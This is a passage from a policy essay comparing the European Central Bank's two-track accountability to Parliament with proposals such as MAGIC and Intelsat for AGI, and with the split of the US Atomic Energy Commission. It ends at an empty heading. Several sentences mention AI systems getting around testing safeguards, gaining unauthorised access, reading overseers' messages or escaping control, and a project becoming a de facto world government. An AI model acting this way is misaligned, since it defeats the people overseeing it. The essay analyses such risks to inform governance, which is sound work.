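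Complete separation would be harmful here. Without the inspectors' finding, the central bankers might lend to a bank that cannot recover. They might also refuse a sound bank because of a false rumour that supervisors could have corrected. The ECB's emergency rule therefore rightly requires the supervisors to tell the central bankers what they know. Article 25 also lets the central bankers keep monitoring the solvency of the banks they lend to, which gives them a second opinion.

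Once the bank has the loan, however, the risk of a conflict of interest grows. If the supervisors then declare the bank insolvent, the lending stops and the bank will probably fail the next day. The national central bank may lose money if the collateral sells for less than expected, which gives it a reason to want the supervisors to wait. Its governor sits on the Governing Council, which can object to the supervisors' decision. A lender with good collateral might instead want supervisors to close the bank quickly, before the collateral loses value. In both cases, the lender's reasons are unrelated to whether the bank is solvent.

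The case for sharing information is stronger in this example, provided the supervisors reach their own judgement. They could record a dated judgement of the bank's solvency before anyone decides on the loan. An auditor could later check whether that judgement changed once central bank money was at risk.

### Who would answer for the loan

An MEP who wanted to know what had happened would have to ask several people.

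| Question | Who answers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors think the bank was solvent? | Chair of the Supervisory Board, on the supervisory track | Professional secrecy |
| Why did the Governing Council allow the loan? | ECB President, on the monetary track | The Council's proceedings are confidential |
| Why did the national central bank lend, and on what terms? | The national central bank, under national law | The European Parliament has no right to an answer |
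| Did the loan affect the supervisors' judgement? | No one official | It concerns both tracks |

The separation rules exist to settle the last question, which is also the hardest to ask. ECON's Chair could request a special confidential meeting about the supervisors' view. But the 2013 agreement, according to its preamble, does not cover the exchange of confidential information about monetary policy or the ECB's other non-supervisory tasks. The Chair of the Supervisory Board could therefore discuss the bank's losses, within the limits of secrecy law, but not the confidential reasons for allowing the loan. The monetary track has no equivalent meeting where ECON's leaders could hear those reasons.

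Parliament could reduce the problem by questioning both sides together. Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB's other representatives on the Supervisory Board can attend a public hearing with the Chair if Parliament and the ECB agree. The Vice-Chair would be the obvious choice, because he also takes part in the Governing Council's decisions. He would still have to keep the Council's discussions confidential, but he would find it harder to refer questions to someone else.

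At a hearing on 20 March 2025, the Polish MEP Hanna Gronkiewicz-Waltz asked why the ECB's supervisors had not forced banks with business in Russia to apply sanctions. Lagarde replied that the matter fell to the SSM and that she was "very attentive to respecting the Chinese Wall" between it and the ECB (European Parliament, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde*, 2025). "Chinese wall" is a common term in finance for a barrier between departments with conflicting interests, and it also appears in the title of a legal study of Article 25, *‘Chinese Walls’ within the European Central Bank*.

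Lagarde added that supervisors had taken steep measures against at least two of the banks, so Gronkiewicz-Waltz got part of an answer. When another MEP asked about UniCredit's stake in Commerzbank, Lagarde confirmed that the ECB had decided not to oppose it but declined to comment further because the SSM was in charge. She was right that the Chair is the proper witness, but she presides over the Governing Council, without which such decisions would have no legal force. The separation rules help MEPs find the right witness, but they also give each witness an acceptable reason to refer questions to the other.

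### The payment system the ECB runs and oversees

The ECB and the euro area's national central banks, together called the Eurosystem, also run the systems through which banks pay one another. The main one, T2, settles each payment separately and immediately. In 2025 it handled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth about €1.9 trillion in total, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). At that rate, T2 settles a sum equal to the euro area's yearly output about every eight days. Another system, T2S, settles trades in bonds, shares and other securities.

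Lagarde told ECON that four national central banks operate the system, mainly Italy's and Germany's but also France's and Spain's. The Eurosystem also oversees payment systems, setting safety standards for them and checking whether they comply. It oversees both T2 and EURO1, a private system for large payments that competes with T2. The latest report on whether T2's design meets the standards came from the Eurosystem's own overseers, led by the ECB, according to the Bundesbank's *Publications* page.

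The ECB therefore resembles an AGI authority that runs the kind of system it regulates. Article 25 doesn't resolve this conflict, because it separates banking supervisors from the rest of the ECB, not payment overseers from payment operators. The arrangement has advantages, since the overseers understand the technology and T2 has no shareholders who would profit from lower standards. But overseers may be reluctant to publish a poor report on their own institution, and EURO1's owners may wonder whether T2 is checked as strictly as their own system.

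T2S has an annual external audit. The European Court of Auditors' limited remit at the ECB suits a payment system better than supervision, because an auditor can check how long a repair took without questioning a policy decision.

### The outage of 27 February 2025

On 27 February 2025, a piece of storage hardware failed, and so did the mechanism that should have replaced it. Technicians first suspected a database fault and delayed the switch to the backup site while they ran precautionary checks. For most of the day, banks could not settle payments with one another through T2. The operators processed a few dozen payments by hand, and thousands of people in Greece and Austria got their salaries, pensions or benefits late, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

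Sources differ on how long the outage lasted. The ECB's annual report gives about ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S. *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, seems to put the start at 08:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2. TimesLIVE reports that settlement resumed at 18:00. Those times would mean that T2S was down for almost ten hours and T2 for less than eight, roughly the reverse of the ECB's figures. A later report, Euronext's *ECB payment system suffers second outage*, gives seven hours for T2.

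T2 still met its availability target for the year, reaching 99.8 per cent against the required 99.7. The ECB measures availability from 02:30 to 18:45 on business days, or about 4,140 hours a year. The target therefore allows a little over 12 hours of failure, whether in short interruptions or all on one day. MEPs have no such figure for supervision, but they would have learned very little from this one about the most serious failure of the year.

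Markus Ferber, a German centre-right MEP, raised the outage at the March hearing. He used part of his minute and a half to ask about defence spending and inflation, then asked what the ECB's inquiry into the outage had found and concluded. Lagarde explained the wrong diagnosis and admitted that those who supervise the system thought the repair had taken too long. She said that the central banks involved and a large audit firm would investigate why the backup had not taken over at once, and promised to publish the report. Ferber did not ask a follow-up question.

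This answer was fuller than those MEPs usually get about a bank, because Lagarde had no bank's secrets to protect. The ECB also published the report it had promised, which its Executive Board had assigned to the Market Infrastructure Board, the Eurosystem body that manages these services. The report lists 20 actions on monitoring, backup arrangements, decision-making and communication. The ECB says most were complete by the last quarter of 2025, and that the annual audit of T2S will assess whether the measures are appropriate.

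The ECB had relied more on outsiders after an earlier series of failures. Finextra's *ECB draws up action plan to address IT outages* reports that the bank appointed the consultancy Deloitte in December 2020 to review five major incidents, then published the findings and its response in July 2021. The resulting plan included measures on switching to backup systems. The slow switch to backup systems in 2025 shows that an independent review does not guarantee a lasting repair. But such a review gives MEPs an outside assessment to compare with the operator's own, which is harder to get when the system's managers write the main report.

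T2 failed again on 29 June and 6 July 2026, the second time for about 40 minutes. An ECB spokesperson blamed both outages on a software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. The 2025 failure had a different cause, so these outages do not prove that the earlier repairs were inadequate. But Deloitte's review had also led to work on how the Eurosystem introduces software changes, and MEPs could reasonably ask what became of that work.

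Written questions can work well for operational matters, as another exchange at the March hearing shows. Fabio De Masi, a German MEP, asked whether the ECB still used the American company Verizon for telecommunications, and Lagarde said she did not know which company provided what. De Masi then wrote to her. Lagarde (2025) replied on 25 April with a short answer that he could check, which listed three providers (BT, Colt and Telekom Deutschland) and did not include Verizon.

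### Hearings on the digital euro

The outage mattered politically because the ECB wants to run the digital euro, a much more visible system that people would use to pay in shops. A long failure of that system could affect them directly. Members of four of Parliament's eight groups said the outage raised questions about the ECB's ability to run the digital euro, according to Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025).

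ECON has questioned the ECB about this project more regularly than about any other subject. Dreher and colleagues count ten public sessions with the Executive Board member responsible for it between October 2020 and July 2024. The ECB also sent progress reports to the committee and held technical seminars for Parliament's staff.

MEPs' questions became more specific as they learned more. ECB staff sorted the questions by hand and found that early ones were more often about the effects on banks and existing means of payment. Later, MEPs asked more about design, distribution and cost.

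The timing is also unusual, because MEPs and the ECB discuss design and operational choices before the Governing Council endorses them. The ECB could not do this with interest rates, because investors would trade on what they heard and politicians could press for a different decision. It also could not discuss in public whether to close a particular bank. These risks are smaller for a payment app, and changing the design is much cheaper before anyone has built it.

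The sessions have continued since the 2024 elections. On 24 March 2026, ECON questioned Piero Cipollone, the Executive Board member responsible for the digital euro. Some MEPs on the right worried about financial stability, customers moving money out of banks, and whether the authorities could trace payments, according to Agence Europe's *Banks, financial stability, interoperability, confidentiality, accessibility... MEPs discuss implications of digital euro*. PYMNTS reports that the ECB has approved a plan to launch the digital euro by 2029.

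In some respects these hearings amount to a third track for operational work. They have their own subject and witness, and MEPs can comment while the ECB can still change its plans. MEPs also have more leverage here than over interest rates or individual banks, because the ECB cannot issue a digital euro without a law that Parliament helps to write. Lagarde acknowledged this in March 2025, when she told the committee that the project was "subject to all of you".

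But no agreement like the one on supervision obliges the ECB to continue the sessions, although Lagarde wrote in a letter to an MEP that she and Cipollone "remain committed to engaging regularly with the European Parliament". MEPs also get their influence from their vote on the law, as they did from a vote on another law in 2013, and they will lose much of it once they have passed the law. The Commission's proposal includes detailed reporting requirements for the period afterwards, so MEPs could use the vote to secure regular hearings as well.

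The hearings also cover a system the ECB is still designing. Dreher and colleagues describe them as the first structured, regular exchange on a specific topic, so there was no similar exchange on T2 before the outage. Anyone asking about T2 had only a few minutes of the President's time, which also had to cover inflation, tariffs and defence spending.

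## Whether the reasons for two tracks hold for an AGI authority

The ECB runs a payment system and also checks whether it is safe. A combined AGI authority would have the same double role over a far more powerful technology. It would regulate other people's AI work by licensing it, inspecting it and stopping it if necessary. It would also train and operate AI systems, keep them secure and decide who can use them. Security would be a large part of the job because a trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

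An authority that builds its own AGI can end up regulating other developers even without the power to license them. If it took most of the world's advanced chips for its own training, too few would be left for anyone else to build a comparable system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how this could happen in the United States, where the Defense Production Act lets the President control the distribution of certain essential supplies. This could amount to a de facto ban on large training runs outside a government project, although experts disagree about how likely that is.

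### Two proposals and their gaps

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would stop everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10²⁴ calculations in total, mainly by ordering cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. They would also check one another's enforcement. Strictly speaking, MAGIC would operate AI and its members would regulate it.

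MAGIC would be extremely secretive. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and risk prison for breaking confidentiality agreements. It would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

Hausenloy and colleagues write much less about who would watch over MAGIC. They mention a monitoring agency for safety techniques and suggest that an auditing mechanism "could be complementary to MAGIC", but do not explain who would run either or what it could do if it found a problem. *Taking control* (2023), a related paper, promises "democratic oversight" of MAGIC, but has "world leaders and AI experts" decide when innovation would be safe. Many of those leaders would be elected, but they would not form an elected assembly that could question the people in charge of MAGIC.

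*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a much more detailed plan called Intelsat for AGI. It is named after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The new body would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. It would own the resulting models and share the profits among its investors. It would be a regulator as well as an operator, because the draft treaty would require members to accept its oversight and get its approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times MAGIC's suggested limit.

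Governments would control the body, with votes based on their shares of ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the vote. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include approving another organisation's training run or changing the limit of 10²⁷, so the United States could apparently decide both alone.

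The two-thirds rule may also fail to stop the United States from passing major decisions alone. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares on sale to newcomers, but would have no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent. The plan's main text guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. This is an inference from the plan's figures, and better drafting could fix the problem.

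Forethought relies more on physical safeguards than on outside scrutiny. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty does not provide for a parliament, a court or an outside inspector.

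### No such authority exists

The existing international bodies have neither kind of power. The UN General Assembly set up two in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a dialogue to build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Accascina (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI company's work. Britain and the United States test leading models, but under voluntary agreements with the companies.

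Most current proposals would create a regulator and leave others to operate the AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It would ban developing AI beyond human level and allow some other work only under international supervision.

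UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His technology envoy called the proposal "not a treaty" and "not regulation", according to a UN News report republished by Global Issues. A combined authority is therefore much further off than a regulator. The most detailed plan for a combined authority is also tentative, since its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop it further.

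### Which of the ECB's reasons apply

Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, while Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for copying Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Neither plan uses the ECB as a model, so the verdicts in this table are inferences.

| Reason at the ECB | Regulating AI | Operating AI |
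|---|---|---|
| No measurable target, so overseers need to see how supervisors reason | Holds | Holds |
| Decisions bind named firms | Holds more strongly than for banks | Holds mainly for contracts with developers |
| Legislators can rewrite the rules | Holds for a national body, barely for a global one | Holds for a national body, barely for a global one |
| National parliaments lost control | Holds mainly for countries with leading AI companies | Barely holds, as no country has an AGI to hand over |
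| Politicians may put quick benefits first | Holds | Holds, but governments would run Intelsat for AGI |

An AI regulator would be as hard to judge by results as a bank supervisor. A year without a disaster could mean that its inspections worked, that nobody tried anything dangerous, or that somebody trained a dangerous model in secret. Counting the illegal training runs it found would not show which of these had happened, because a regulator that found none might be bad at detecting them.

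Operating seems easier to measure, since the ECB has an availability target for T2, its main payment system. An AGI operator could publish similar figures, along with test scores and revenue, but a model could be available all year and still be unsafe. The Intelsat for AGI treaty would also require models to be secure against theft, even by a state-level cyberattack. A year without a known theft might mean that the defences held or that a theft went undetected.

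MAGIC comes closest to having a yardstick. It would build "provably safe" models and stop if it could not prove their safety. If outsiders could check such a proof, they would learn more from it than MEPs learn about monetary policy from the inflation rate. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that substantial evidence for safer designs is lacking, and MAGIC's secrecy would make its proofs hard for outsiders to check. The best argument for the ECB's lighter monetary track, that everyone can see whether prices are stable, therefore does not apply to operating AI.

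The argument about named firms is stronger for AI regulation than for banking. If the authority stopped a company's training run, it might destroy the company's main business. A bank can challenge a supervisory decision that threatens its business at the Court of Justice, but the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI provides no court. The company would also be asking a competitor for permission, because the authority would sell access to its own models and pay its investors a share of the profits. The ECB's supervisors do not compete with the banks they supervise. People put at risk by a decision that was too lenient would probably have no case to bring, as in banking.

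Most operating decisions, by contrast, would affect everyone at once, as an interest rate does. The main exception is the choice of a developer, because the contract would be very valuable to whoever won it. Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. MEPs questioned the ECB closely when it chose Amazon to help with the digital euro, and overseers could examine the choice of an AI developer in the same way.

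MEPs also have good reason to ask how banking rules work, because they help to write them. Intelsat for AGI would itself set and apply the limit on other people's training runs. Governments could amend its treaty with two-thirds of the votes, which is easier than changing the ECB's Statute, where every EU country must agree. But the United States could block any amendment, and no elected assembly would vote on one.

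The treaty does at least have an end date. Governments would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The deadline would guarantee one chance to rewrite the rules, but that chance could come several years after the authority had built its most powerful system, when governments would probably find it hardest to impose new limits.

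The German constitutional court valued the ECB's reports and hearings partly because the EU's legislators could act on them by changing or abolishing the system. For a global AI authority, the only governments able to do that might be the ones already running it. If the authority were purely national, its legislature could change the law.

The loss of national control is a weaker argument for two tracks at an AGI authority, because most countries have little control over advanced AI to lose. Accascina describes how, in 2026, the White House suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model for everyone, then two weeks later allowed its release to about a hundred American institutions. European officials could only complain. A country in that position would gain influence by joining an international authority.

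The United States has far more to give up, since it hosts many of the leading companies and can already restrict their models. But it would also have most of the votes. Loss of control is therefore a better argument for giving the US Congress special rights than for a global assembly, which is a problem for anyone who wants the authority to represent the world.

The case for protection from politicians applies to both functions. A government that wants growth before an election has reason to ask a regulator to approve a risky training run quickly, or an operator to release a profitable model early. The argument for central bank independence may be even stronger for an AGI authority, because a country can raise interest rates after a mistake but cannot take back a model once somebody has copied it.

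ECB supervisors may not take instructions from governments, and accountability makes up for that independence. The board of Intelsat for AGI, however, would consist of representatives of countries that had supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment. These representatives would act for their governments, so accountability would mainly serve to protect people from those governments, which might use AGI against rivals or their own citizens.

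### The argument for lighter oversight of operations

Security is the best reason for a lighter operating track, because every person who can inspect the weights or their defences is another person a spy can bribe or hack. A leaked supervisory file may ruin a bank, but leaked weights would give the thief a permanent copy of the system. Forethought notes that involving more countries could make information security harder, and a large oversight committee would add to the problem.

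Speed also matters, because some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months. Forethought gives the example of algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If overseers waited five weeks for letters and three months for records, as MEPs do, the operator might already have replaced the system they were discussing.

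Lighter oversight might also protect the operator from capture by one government. If politicians can summon the managers and demand explanations, the politicians from the most powerful member country will have the most influence over the managers. Managers who answered to fewer politicians might find it easier to refuse a president who wanted the system to serve one country's interests.

Each of these arguments has some force, but they are better reasons to set limits on oversight than to weaken it overall. Overseers would not need a model's weights to ask why managers had deployed it despite a bad test result. They would need the test result and a record of the decision, which could also be sensitive but would not let a thief run the model.

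The argument from speed is much stronger for stopping a system than for releasing one. If a model behaves dangerously, someone has to be able to switch it off before a committee meets. A release can usually wait, and Forethought's plan requires a two-thirds vote for it. One purpose of giving the project a monopoly is to provide "breathing space" to slow development down. That would give managers more time to explain themselves, although competition would put them under more pressure to cut corners if the monopoly failed.

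Secrecy is also a poor defence against capture. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the United States would host half the data centres and hold most of the votes. If the American government began to take control of the system, staff who could not speak to outsiders would find it hard to warn the other members. Kill switches would help only if those members learned of the takeover in time to use them.

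### Discretion and power over the overseers

An AGI operator would have much wider discretion than a central bank. The EU treaties give the ECB a main objective, stable prices, which it pursues with a limited set of tools. Forethought proposes a very broad aim for its project, "to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. Managers could use that aim to justify very different decisions. For example, they might have to choose between using their computing power for medical research and selling it to companies, with part of the profits going to poorer countries. Either could plausibly benefit humanity, and no figure would show afterwards that they had chosen wrongly.

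More seriously, the operator could gain power over the people meant to oversee it. Part of this power would be economic. Intelsat for AGI would let its members buy the most advanced chips. Countries outside it that stayed "in good standing" would receive some of the profits and could buy access to some of its models. The body itself would decide which countries were in good standing, and those that were not would lose all AI-related trade. A government that depended on these benefits might hesitate to criticise the authority. Its officials might also depend on the authority's own AI to understand what the authority was doing, although that is an inference rather than part of the plan.

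The ECB has some power of this kind. It could put great pressure on a country's government by blocking emergency loans to that country's banks. But the ECB answers for these loans under the monetary track, where Parliament's rights are weaker. The ECB's split into two tracks therefore looks like a warning for an AGI authority, since some of the ECB's greatest power over governments comes with the lighter oversight.

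AI could also give the authority technical power over its overseers. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. An operator with much more capable AI might read its inspectors' messages, and a system that escaped its operator's control might do so without permission. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the further possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This depends on rapid progress that may never happen, but no comparable event could turn the ECB into a government.

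If an authority had two tracks, operations should probably get the stricter one. A regulator can do great harm by licensing a dangerous system or blocking a useful one, but it depends on others to build and run AI, while an operator has the AI itself. The case for stricter oversight of operations follows from combining the ECB's reasons for oversight with the powers the proposals would give an operator, though no proposal draws this conclusion from the ECB's experience.

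### An authority without a parliament

Citizens elect the European Parliament directly, and its members can question the ECB without belonging to the ECB or to a government that runs it. No comparable elected body exists for the whole world. Even if every other part of the ECB's system suited an AGI authority, somebody would still have to approve appointments, read the records and ask the questions.

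Proposals for AI governance contain several partial substitutes. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes five separate institutions: a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency for standards and monitoring, a laboratory for joint research, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The last column of the table and the entire row on national parliaments are inferences.

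| Substitute | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Governments on the authority's board (Forethought) | Votes on major decisions and access to kill switches | Distance, because the board would be judging its own work |
| Separate council, agency and dispute body (*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*) | A check on the laboratory by bodies that do not run it | Elected members |
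| Auditors or inspectors (Hausenloy and colleagues; Accascina) | People who can understand technical evidence | A mandate from voters |
| The UN's scientific panel and dialogue | Evidence, and a forum for many countries | Access to confidential files and power over appointments |
| National parliaments of member countries | Elected members who can question their own ministers | A view of the whole authority |

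Government representatives would have the most power of these substitutes, but they would be poor at public scrutiny. Like the Eurogroup's finance ministers, they would probably meet in private and might want to protect companies at home. They would also share responsibility for the authority's decisions. A separate council could avoid sharing that responsibility if its members did not also run the laboratory.

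Representation would be very unequal too. Forethought calls its proposed group of founding countries "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get international control. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the shares for countries in good standing and divides half of that equally among them. If all 193 UN members qualified, each would get less than 0.03 per cent from that half, plus an amount based on its population. A country would still need to invest more than 1 per cent to have a seat on the board.

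UN bodies involve more countries but have less power. Guterres said that 111 countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in an AI debate, according to the Berliner Zeitung report *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Even at the UN, the choice of speakers can be narrow. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, nobody from civil society spoke. The only outside speakers were company heads and Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

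Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue for an international AI agency to keep a few companies or powerful states from determining the technology's future. An agency might reduce that risk, but it would still need to answer to a parliament. The ECB is itself a kind of international agency, and the EU still saw a need to make it answer to elected politicians.

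Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has suggested a remedy that needs no assembly. At the November summit she said that countries should buy AI only on condition that they can switch it off. This would give a small state a sanction that MEPs do not have over the ECB, but it would work only for systems the country used itself. Barbados could not switch off a model running elsewhere that attacked its banks.

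Existing national parliaments are probably the most realistic source of elected overseers. All nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI are democracies, and their parliaments could question the ministers or officials who cast their countries' votes on the board. They could also demand oversight rights before approving the treaty, as the European Parliament did in 2013 when it held back a law that governments needed. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI includes such rights, so this suggestion too is an inference from the ECB's history.

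The US Congress would matter most, because of America's votes and data centres, but it can struggle to control even its own government. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the 2026 elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

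Wiblin thinks Congress could still make progress, for example by using must-pass bills, which a government cannot easily do without. That would resemble the European Parliament's strategy in 2013. He also sees signs that mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress might attract enough support to survive a veto. But members of Congress answer to American voters. People in countries without much of a stake in the authority would have to rely on other countries' representatives to ask the questions they cared about.

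## Ways to oversee an authority that runs what it regulates

An AGI authority that regulated other developers and also built its own systems could answer for the two jobs in at least four ways. It could copy the ECB, with strict oversight of its regulators and lighter oversight of its operators. It could answer for both jobs under the same strict rules. It could let an outside inspector watch its operating arm. Or governments could create two bodies, so that the operator needed a licence from a separate regulator, as a private company would.

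The table sketches how each design might work. "Parliament" stands for whatever elected overseers the authority has, such as a joint committee from its member countries' parliaments.

| Design | Who appoints the heads | Who sees confidential files | Who can stop the work | Who judges the authority's own safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter oversight of operations | Parliament approves the head of regulation; governments choose the head of operations | A few members of parliament, for regulation only | The authority's managers | The authority |
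| One strict track | Parliament approves both heads | A few members of parliament, for both jobs | The authority's managers | The authority first, then parliament |
| Outside inspector | Parliament approves both heads and separately appoints the inspector | The inspector sees all operating files and reports to parliament | The inspector, for operations | The inspector |
| Two bodies | Parliament approves the head of each | The regulator sees the operator's files | The regulator, by suspending a licence | The regulator |

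If the authority had no inspector or separate regulator, the managers responsible for a dangerous test would decide whether to stop it and would write the first account of anything that went wrong. Internal barriers like the ECB's could separate regulators from operators, but both would still work for the same leaders.

### One agency for bombs, reactors and safety

The United States once combined similar jobs in nuclear energy. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members managed what was then virtually a government monopoly. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The law required the AEC both to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from radiation.

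The AEC also developed and tested nuclear weapons, and according to another NRC history, weapons and promotion took up most of its attention and resources. It owned laboratories and test reactors and paid for the development of new designs, but electricity companies owned and ran the commercial power plants. An AGI authority that competed with the companies it licensed would have a greater conflict of interest than the AEC did.

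The AEC's regulators were short of money and staff. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the agency, called them "weak and undernourished". They had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff. In 1969 the AEC spent less than 4 per cent of its civilian reactor budget on regulation and the rest on development. Regulation's share had risen to 14 per cent by 1974, but a short history by the NRC reports that between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload rose by about 600 per cent and their numbers by only about 50 per cent.

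The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling. Nuclear fuel gives off heat even after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. Safety in large plants therefore depended heavily on the emergency system, which nobody had tested properly.

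The AEC had planned an experimental reactor for such tests. But it moved money from that project and other safety research to breeder reactors, a new type that it hoped would provide almost unlimited energy. Its own regulatory staff and safety advisers complained.

In preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model reactor, and never reached the core. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even withheld it from the Joint Committee, the congressional committee that oversaw it. According to the NRC, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder at the time, and electricity companies were pressing for faster licences.

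The news came out anyway, and the AEC eventually held hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final safety rule made small but important changes to the one the AEC had rushed out in 1971. The regulators may therefore have been roughly right about the engineering, but the secrecy had made it hard to trust them.

The NRC's historians give a fairly balanced account, although they might be expected to favour the split that created their agency. They describe the AEC's regulation as conscientious and some of the AEC's critics as one-sided. They also note that Americans' general distrust of government after the Vietnam War hurt the AEC, so the AEC's structure does not explain all of its trouble.

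### What the split changed

Until it was split up, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One critic said that letting it regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". During the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974, President Nixon also wanted a separate agency, which could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that supporters of nuclear power therefore agreed with its critics that different agencies should promote and regulate it.

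President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over most of the rest. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

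The NRC could now settle safety questions without a superior who was also responsible for developing reactors. The Senate committee also wanted it to have its own safety researchers. Otherwise it would have had to rely on ERDA's staff and outside contractors, much as the AEC's regulators had. The committee's bill guaranteed the new regulator access to ERDA's information and facilities for licensing. It also required prompt reports to Congress and the public about abnormal events at licensed plants.

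The committee also proposed a security bureau equal in rank to the one for reactor safety, because an internal AEC study had found that companies' protection of material that terrorists could make into bombs was "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. One reason was that the regulators gave reactor safety a higher priority. An AI regulator would face a similar choice about whether to give security its own bureau, because the staff who test whether a model is safe may not be the right people to check whether someone can steal it.

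But the separate regulator did not get power over everything the developer ran. The Senate Committee on Government Operations extended licensing to certain ERDA demonstration reactors and waste stores that would lead to commercial use, but did not propose extending it to the military work ERDA inherited from the AEC. A similar exception would defeat the purpose of splitting an AGI authority, since the operator's most secret systems might also be its most dangerous.

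### What the split did not cure

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped, but the accident severely tested a regulator that had been independent for four years.

*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, part of the 1979 report by President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, found that "some of the old promotional philosophy still influences the regulatory practices". The agency's inspectors often failed to make independent evaluations, and the agency relied heavily on the industry's own records. It had licensed the damaged reactor 13 months before the accident with several safety issues unresolved. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put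 the reports together.

People disagree about what happened afterwards. POGO, an American watchdog group, claims in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the NRC gave way to industry for nearly twenty years and left serious safety problems unfixed. The NRC (2014), which is not a neutral source, says that separating the regulator from the promoter made American oversight credible. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the agency, most recently through a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump.

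After the split, regulators no longer worked for an agency that promoted nuclear power, which had been one important reason to go easy on it. They could still sympathise with the industry, especially since most of them had come from the AEC, and they still depended on the industry for information. Separation helps most with the conflict of interest inside an agency. Dealing with sympathy and dependence requires money, staff and independent access to the facts, whether there is one body or two.

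### An AI incident under the 2013 agreement

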